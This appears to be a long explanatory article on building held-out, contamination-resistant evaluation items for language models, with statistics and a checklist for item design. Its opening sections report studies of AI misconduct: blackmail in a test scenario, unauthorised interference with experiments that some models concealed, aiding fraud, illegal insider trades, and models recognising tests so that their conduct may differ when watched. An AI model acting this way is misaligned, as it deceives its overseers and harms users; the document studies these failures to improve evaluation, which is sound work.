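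Anthropic's released models show why a broader assessment is necessary. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so on this test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

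New scenarios have also exposed problems that the old test doesn't cover. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put recent models from six developers in simulated jobs and looked for misconduct. They found models interfering with work they objected to, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling data and coaching people to disclose confidential information. In a simulated AI laboratory, Claude Opus 4.8 interfered with an experiment without permission in 5 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11.

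These results show that a model can get a perfect score on the blackmail test and still commit other kinds of misconduct. They don't show how often models misbehave in real jobs or which model is safest, because the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted some scenarios to the models they were studying. Several of the researchers are from outside Anthropic, but two work there, so the study isn't a fully independent check.

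### When a published test makes a model look worse

Familiarity with a test usually raises a score, but it might also lower one. Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, studied a scenario that other researchers had published in November 2023. It puts a model under pressure to trade on inside information, and the model should refuse. Henselmans and Libert wrote 200 new versions with the same meaning, split equally into much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer ones than the original. They ran each version 100 times on each model.

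The Aithos foundation published the full results of its research in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*. Qwen 3 made the illegal trade in about 31 percent of runs with the original wording, almost never with the much shorter versions, and rarely with the much longer ones. Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85 percent of runs with the original wording and almost never with the much shorter versions, but its rates on longer versions were high and erratic. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make the trade in every run.

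A tester who used only the published wording would conclude that Qwen 3 often breaks the law under pressure, whereas one who used only the short versions would conclude that it never does. Henselmans and Libert think that training on the published prompt may have created a blind spot around it.

The original study described how GPT-4 made the trade and then concealed it, so a model trained on accounts of the study could plausibly have learned how the story continues. Kutasov and colleagues explain blackmail in a similar way. They think Claude took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do.

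But the results don't establish that exposure was the cause. Claude Haiku 3, whose training data predates the prompt, also did worst on the original and on versions of similar length. Aithos accepts that the original's combination of length, structure and framing may provoke bad behaviour. That would be unsurprising, because researchers tend to publish scenarios that produce striking results. The much shorter versions may also put less pressure on the model.

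Sensitivity to wording is another explanation. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) found that superficial edits to an insider-trading scenario could raise three models' violation rates from zero to between 70 and 88 percent. When wording has this much effect, a model will commit many more violations under some wordings than others, even if it has seen none of them before. The published prompt is therefore a poor measure of these models' general conduct, whether or not they saw it in training.

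### Recognising a test without knowing its answer

A model can remember a test's answer only if the test contaminated its training data, but it can recognise a test it has never seen, because tests often look artificial. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In the travel agency simulation, the clue might be an inbox where every email is relevant, or a mistake that emerges just before the manager asks for a summary.

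Recognising a test of conduct can give a model the answer, because any model that can state the rule about honesty can tell what the examiner hopes to see. Recognition helps very little on a medical vignette, where the model still has to work out which drug caused the patient's cough. Keeping a new scenario private protects against memorised answers, but a model can still recognise the scenario as a test and give the expected answer.

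It is hard to measure whether a model recognises a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's figures for two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. But unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0 percent with Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent with Opus 4.6. A model can therefore mention tests less often than its predecessor while being better at recognising them. Asking afterwards doesn't establish whether the model recognised the test while it was acting, because the question itself raises the possibility.

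In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition in models' internal activity. In each of six open models, they found a direction that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But the two sets of prompts came from different sources, so this direction may partly reflect their style, as with Nabi's direction for reasoning and recall. The direction also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested.

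In a more direct check, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised a test. None of the existing methods they tried reliably predicted the symbol from the model's internal activity.

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently. Donnelly and colleagues review experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested altered its conduct, and others in which adding or removing remarks about a test made little difference to its answers. In Lynch and colleagues' laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. There were too few runs to show an effect in either direction, but suspecting a test didn't ensure good behaviour.

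The uncertainty can still make a good score impossible to interpret. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one of Anthropic's models because the model so often said it was being tested.

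## How should held-out scenario questions be designed?

Test writers have five main ways to produce questions that a model hasn't seen. Each one prevents a different kind of recall and leaves others possible:

| Design | What the model can't have memorised | What it may still recall | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | The item, unless it leaks | Public questions with the same solution | Outsiders can't check the items |
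| Items written after the training data ends | The item | Older questions with the same solution | Writers must keep producing more |
| Generated items | The answer to that version | The template and its method | Some items are faulty or repetitive |
| Invented worlds or languages | The facts | General procedures | Strange material causes mistakes of its own |
| Problems nobody had solved | The answer | Known methods | Such problems are few and usually hard to mark |

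### A private twin for GSM8K

The best-known private test is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school mathematics problems. People wrote the problems without help from language models to resemble those in the public GSM8K (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). If a model did much better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, it had probably learned something specific to the public questions.

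The writers drafted 2,108 problems. A second group solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem where the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A quality audit cut the number to 1,375, and the team then removed more so the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K. Writers who want 1,000 sound items of this simple kind should therefore plan on about 1,750 drafts.

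Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k only works if the two sets are equally hard. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five and succeeded 22 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. These checks make a large difference in difficulty unlikely, though 14 people are too few to rule out a small one.

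Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Most versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. A model that gets 80 percent of such problems right could show a gap of about 3 points by chance, so only the larger drops are meaningful for a single model. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to drop further, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. Phi-2 dropped by 6 percent but still solved more than half of the new problems.

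All these models are old now, and the problems are too easy for current models. The method is still useful, but GSM1k contains only short word problems, so it can't show whether a model depends more on familiarity when a question has a scenario.

Zhang and colleagues also couldn't keep the problems fully private, because testing commercial models meant sending the problems to the companies that run them. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but left some finished problems out of the test in case that happened. They also promised to publish everything by June 2025 so that outsiders could check the work.

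### Secret but familiar

An unpublished vignette can still be a semantic duplicate of material that any model has probably trained on. Suppose an examiner writes a vignette on paper about a postman who develops a dry cough after he starts taking ramipril, a close relative of lisinopril, and shows it to nobody. Public question banks already contain many cases with the same solution. This is likely to happen often, because examiners learn from the same textbooks and think of the same instructive cases.

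Rewording old cases only partly prevents models from relying on recall. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, wrote 180 vignettes in 16 medical specialties. Some came from real patients, some were invented by physicians, and others were adapted from textbooks, lectures and training material. The physicians reworded the adapted cases partly to reduce overlap with text that models might have trained on. Rewording prevents a model from completing a memorised passage, but each case keeps its original solution, which the model may also have memorised.

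Labelling each question by the type of reasoning it requires is a partial remedy. In the same study, the physicians wrote out the reasoning that should lead to each vignette's diagnosis and recorded its main type. They classed 57 of the 180 vignettes as "case recognition", meaning that a doctor would solve them by recognising a familiar pattern. These are good tests of diagnosis, but a tester interested in applied reasoning should report them separately from the cases that need several steps.

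### Questions newer than the model

Questions written after a model's training data ends don't need to be kept secret. The International Mathematical Olympiad provides six such problems a year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that several AI models solved five of the six in July 2025. They can't have memorised the solutions, although they had surely been trained on problems from decades of earlier Olympiads.

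Six problems are too few for most purposes, so some tests collect new items continuously. LiveCodeBench gathers problems from programming contests and records their dates, so a tester can use only those newer than a given model. This works only if the maintainers keep adding problems and testers use the dates. Version 6 contains problems up to spring 2025, and developers may well have trained their 2026 models on them. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B scored 92.4 percent on that version, but a reader can't tell how much of that score reflects skill at new problems.

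AllSpark focused mainly on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks designed to avoid contamination. Each task comes with a long document that sets out rules, facts or procedures, and the model has to apply them. In September 2026 the best model in AllSpark's comparison scored 27.6 percent. That comparison leaves out the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The marking is also strict, since an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion on a list.

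Practice can raise a model's score even on a test like CL-bench, without using any of the test's items. AllSpark took public documents in 16 of CL-bench's 18 categories, had language models write questions about them, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the results. The model's score rose from 13.7 to 22.8 percent, then to 24.6 percent after reinforcement learning. The grader used during reinforcement learning followed CL-bench's marking instructions word for word.

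But the same model also improved on tests other than CL-bench, from 62.6 to 69.8 percent on another test of long documents and from 57.7 to 69.3 percent on a test of following instructions, while its programming scores either fell or barely changed. It seems to have learned something general about using documents. A tester who had looked only at CL-bench couldn't have distinguished this from a shallow generalization.

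### Generated cases and invented languages

Writing new items by hand is slow, but a program can fill in a template as often as the tester likes. It can even generate a new version for each run, to be used only once. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that a template with new numbers covers only a tiny part of the space of possible problems.

Asking a language model for entirely new scenarios gives more variety, but perhaps less than expected. AllSpark found that documents models wrote from scratch tended to be logically simple and similar to each other. The team therefore started with real documents, such as court opinions and technical standards, and had a model change the names and numbers, renumber the sections and shuffle the lists. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it. Once the standard had been rewritten, the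 model scored almost zero without the document, because what it remembered no longer matched. The procedure is cheap, and it produced nearly 10,000 training examples from 3,515 documents without human writers. People would still need to check test items, since one faulty item in a test does more harm than one faulty example in a training set.

Invented facts stop a model from relying on what it knows about the real world, as the fictitious people in *MemoReason* did. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) went further and invented languages. To test the claim that models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which, they chose rules whose correct results look nothing like ordinary text. They described the rules in English, gave no examples of correct output, and ran each rule 50 times on each model.

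One language consisted of letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might use these pairs just because they appeared in the prompt, so a control prompt listed the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In a typical GPT-4o run, 57 percent of the letter pairs were rare ones when the model was told to write in the language, compared with 0.2 percent in the control. Both prompts contained the list, so the model was responding to the instructions about it.

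The translation tasks were harder. In one, the ending *-qw* marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, and the other endings change roles too, so copying an ending gives the wrong tense. Qwen3 with written reasoning sometimes translated whole passages exactly. Another version used mostly numbers and punctuation, so that the answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity to the right answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

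To check whether these tasks could have been in the models' training data, the researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the phrases, in unrelated contexts. Together with the exact translations, this is good evidence that at least one model could follow complicated rules that were absent from its training data. But the study used a lenient standard for most of its rules, counting any reliable movement in the right direction as success, and the models are old.

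The failures are harder to interpret. The tasks that models found hardest were roughly those whose answers break into the most unusual tokens, so the models may have understood the rules and had trouble with the symbols. A scenario test has no reason to take on this problem. The writer can invent the facts and leave the language alone:

> Two new drugs can cause a dry cough. The cough begins 10 to 20 days after the first dose of quorvaline, or within 5 days of the first dose of fennovar. A patient takes the first dose of both on 1 March and starts coughing on 4 March. Which drug is the more likely cause?

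The answer is fennovar, but if the cough starts on 14 March, the answer changes to quorvaline. No model can associate either name with coughing. A model can still use the familiar routine of comparing dates. That is fine if the question tests whether the model applies that routine, but not if it is meant to show fresh analysis.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The surest way to rule out a memorised answer is to ask a question with no known answer. Quanta Magazine notes that Olympiad problems, however difficult, have known solutions, and that success on them didn't necessarily mean AI would contribute to research. By November 2026 AI had made such contributions, including the proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s.

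The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids have many more terms, but the only difference is still that some of the determinant's terms are negative. This difference matters for how quickly each can be calculated. With shortcuts, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a polynomial in the grid's size *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*⁴. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

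Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, checked by the proof-verification program Lean. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the permanent needs at least

2^Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))

operations, where Ω means "at least some constant times". Since *n*ᵏ equals 2^(*k* log *n*), this eventually overtakes *n*ᵏ for every fixed *k*, so no polynomial is enough. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports. The true cost may be far higher than either bound, because the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations.

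The models could not have recalled the answers, because nobody had them yet. These proofs are therefore evidence against the view that language models can only return what is in their training data. The models may well have used known techniques, as people do in their proofs, but they still had to find the combination that worked.

We can learn much less from the proofs about what an ordinary scenario test measures. Valiant had already stated the problem exactly, so the models didn't have to work out what the question was, the step where the stories in ContextMATH caused trouble. A proof is also a single success, and we can't turn it into a score without a list of the problems the same systems failed to solve. A model that can prove a theorem may still overlook the date in a cough vignette, because the proof allows a long search with a checker at the end, while the vignette depends on noticing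 a detail in a familiar-looking case.

Unsolved problems are harder to use outside mathematics because the answers are difficult to mark. Lean can check a proof that no human has seen before, but nothing comparable exists for a diagnosis or a business decision. The nearest equivalent in medicine might be a case that will soon have an answer, such as a patient waiting for a biopsy result. A hospital could record the model's diagnosis before the result arrives. Collecting such cases would be slow and would require the patients' consent, but neither the model nor the question writer could know the answer in advance.

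### Does the item need its scenario?

A test item with a new vignette is still a bad one if the question or the options give the answer away.

AllSpark's method of choosing training examples adapts well to this problem. Its "gap check" has a model answer each question twice, once with the document and once from memory. Another model marks both answers against a list of criteria. Let *p*₊ be the share of criteria met with the document and *p*₋ the share met without it. AllSpark kept an example only if

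*p*₊ ≥ 0.60, *p*₋ ≤ 0.30 and *p*₊ − *p*₋ ≥ 0.40.

Of the generated examples, 32.5 percent failed, even though the pipeline was designed to produce questions that require the document. A test writer who skips this step can therefore expect a fair number of questions that can be answered without their scenarios.

For a test item with one correct answer, *p*₊ and *p*₋ can be the share of repeated attempts that succeed. Here are four invented results:

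| Item | Right with scenario (%) | Right without (%) | Gap (points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 15 | 75 | Keep |
| B | 95 | 70 | 25 | Reject, because the rest of the item gives the answer away |
| C | 40 | 5 | 35 | Ask experts whether it is faulty or only hard |
| D | 65 | 28 | 37 | Reject, because the scenario adds too little |

AllSpark would have dropped item C. That makes sense for training, where an example is useless if the model that writes the solutions can't solve it. Applying the same rule to a test would remove the hardest items, including those that current models fail because they don't reason well enough. Human experts should decide whether a hard item has a clear answer.

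With four-option multiple-choice items, the limit of 0.30 would reject about 22 percent of good items, because a model that guesses at random gets more than 3 out of 10 attempts right that often. Asking for open answers during the check avoids this. The models used for the check should not be the ones under test, because keeping the items that a model answers correctly with the scenario would inflate that model's score.

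An item that passes the gap check depends on something in the scenario, but not necessarily on the deciding detail. In the original cough vignette, it could be the word "lisinopril". The tester can check by removing only the deciding detail. In the version where the cough began eight months ago, for example, the answer is reflux. If models usually answer "reflux" with the date and "lisinopril" without it, the item depends on the date. If they answer "reflux" either way, some other clue is leading them to it.

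### Separating scenarios from familiarity

Suppose a model gets 90 percent on published vignettes and 74 percent on new ones. It may have memorised the vignettes, or it may simply know less about the topics in the new set. A tester can investigate by adding context-free items, some published and some new. With 200 items in each cell, invented scores might look like this:

| | Published (%) | New (%) | Fall (points) |
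|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario items | 90 | 74 | 16 |
| Context-free items | 92 | 88 | 4 |

The model loses 4 points on new items even when they have no scenario, so the extra fall on scenarios is 16 − 4 = 12 points. Chance affects all four scores. For a score *p* from *n* independent items, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variances add up, which gives a standard error of

√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 200] ≈ 0.048

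or 4.8 points. The 95 percent interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 4.8, or about 3 to 21 points. So there probably is an extra fall, but 800 items can't say whether it is trivial or enormous. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many items. If the 200 items in a cell came from only 20 templates, they wouldn't be independent and the true interval would be wider.

Matching each scenario item with a context-free partner is a cheaper way to gain precision. A model that doesn't know the fact they share will tend to fail both, and these shared failures cancel out when the tester compares the two formats. The scores above could come from these pairs:

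| | Both right | Only context-free right | Only scenario right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published pairs | 172 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| New pairs | 142 | 34 | 6 | 18 |

If *b* and *c* are the numbers in the two middle columns, the average difference between the formats is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a variance of

[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²] / *n*.

The difference is 2 points for the published pairs and 14 for the new ones, so the extra fall is still 12 points. But the standard error is now 3.7 points, and the interval runs from about 5 to 19. Reaching the same precision with unpaired items would take about 330 items in each cell. The improvement depends on how often a model gets both items in a pair right or both wrong, and pairing unrelated items would bring no gain.

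Bazoge and colleagues benefited from pairing in just this way. They gave models the same 180 vignettes in English and French, and two physicians scored the answers out of 18. GPT-4-Turbo did better in English by only 0.49 points, yet the interval, from 0.25 to 0.73, excludes zero. Two separate sets of 180 vignettes would have struggled to detect so small a difference. (The physicians often disagreed about individual answers, particularly the best ones, so the scores themselves are rougher than this suggests.)

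It is safer to match the new and published sets for difficulty, by giving both to people who know neither, than to match each new item with a published one. The closer the match, the less new the item is, and a perfect match would be a semantic duplicate. If people also score 12 points lower on the new scenarios, the new scenarios are harder, and that is enough to explain the model's drop.

Better still, a team could write all the items at once, publish a random half, and keep the rest private. The halves would then differ in difficulty only by chance. The team would have to wait for models trained after publication, and comparing scores on the two halves would reveal only memorisation of the published items. Training that helps with the whole type of question would raise scores on both halves, as it did when Olmo 3 was trained on murder mysteries.

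### Evidence that the test measures reasoning

Calculations like these are rare in practice. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4 percent included a human baseline. Most defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those defined a concept whose meaning is disputed. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review stops at 2024, so practice may have improved since then.

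Two recent proposals go beyond checking items one by one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) presents the statistical one. Psychologists often look for a few underlying abilities that explain why people who do well on one test do well on others. Applied to language models, this method tends to find one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects model size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything. Another method, from computer science, condenses a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict its scores on new tasks. It doesn't account for measurement error, so it counts quirks of the benchmarks as ability.

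Kearns combines the two methods in a statistical model where size influences a set of capabilities, and those capabilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it described the scores more simply than the psychologists' method and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than the other method. A tester could add new vignettes to such an analysis to see whether, after accounting for size, scores on them follow scores on tests of logic or tests of factual recall. This requires results from many models of known size, but companies rarely disclose the size of the leading models. The analysis also can't distinguish contamination that affects a whole family of tests from a capability.

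*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) proposes starting with a nomological network, a theoretical map of how an ability should relate to other abilities and to observable tasks. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. Freiesleben uses the example of a theory of human abilities in which reasoning consists of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence or planning several steps, and is related to working memory and other broad abilities. Researchers should draw this map before they write any test questions. Otherwise they may test one convenient task and treat it as a measure of reasoning.

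Freiesleben prefers this account to one that counts a test as valid only if the ability exists inside the model and causes the score, because nobody has located anything as broad as reasoning inside a language model. The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that a web of relations can rarely determine what a psychological term means. Freiesleben answers that the webs in psychology are sparse because it is difficult to test the same people on dozens of tasks, which is easy to do with a model.

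That reply is reasonable, but making more predictions won't help if they are all easy to satisfy. "Models that do well on our vignettes will do well on logic puzzles" is almost certain to be true, because stronger models do better on both. Kearns's correction for size would help, as would riskier predictions. One example is that scores on new vignettes will correlate with how often a model changes its answer when a date changes, and much more weakly with its knowledge of side effects. The human map may also be wrong for models, as Freiesleben acknowledges, so a failed prediction could mean that either the test or the map is bad.

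### A sequence for writing and checking items

1. Write one sentence stating what a good score would mean, such as "the model uses dates to judge whether a drug caused a symptom". List the results that would count against it, and the other tests that should and shouldn't agree with this one.
2. Choose the detail that will decide each case. Write two versions in which it leads to different answers, and a context-free question for the background fact. Use invented facts if real-world knowledge would give the answer away.
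3. Search public material for questions with the same solution, by meaning as well as wording. Ask a specialist whether the case reminds them of a standard one, and label it if it does.
4. Have at least two experts answer every version without seeing the key. Drop or rewrite the item if they disagree about the answer.
5. Run the gap check on models that won't be in the comparison. Remove the whole scenario, and then only the deciding detail.
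6. Try the surviving items on people similar to those whose work the model might do. Use their scores to match the published and new sets for difficulty.
7. Before testing any model, fix the number of items, the number of attempts, the marking rules and the main comparison. Estimate the interval at this stage, because 200 items per cell may be too few for the difference that matters.
8. Run every version on every model. Report the scores in each cell with their intervals, count refusals separately, and report how often a model got both versions of a case right.
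9. Keep a log of which companies have received which items, and hold some items back entirely. Set a date for publishing the used ones so that other people can look for mistakes.
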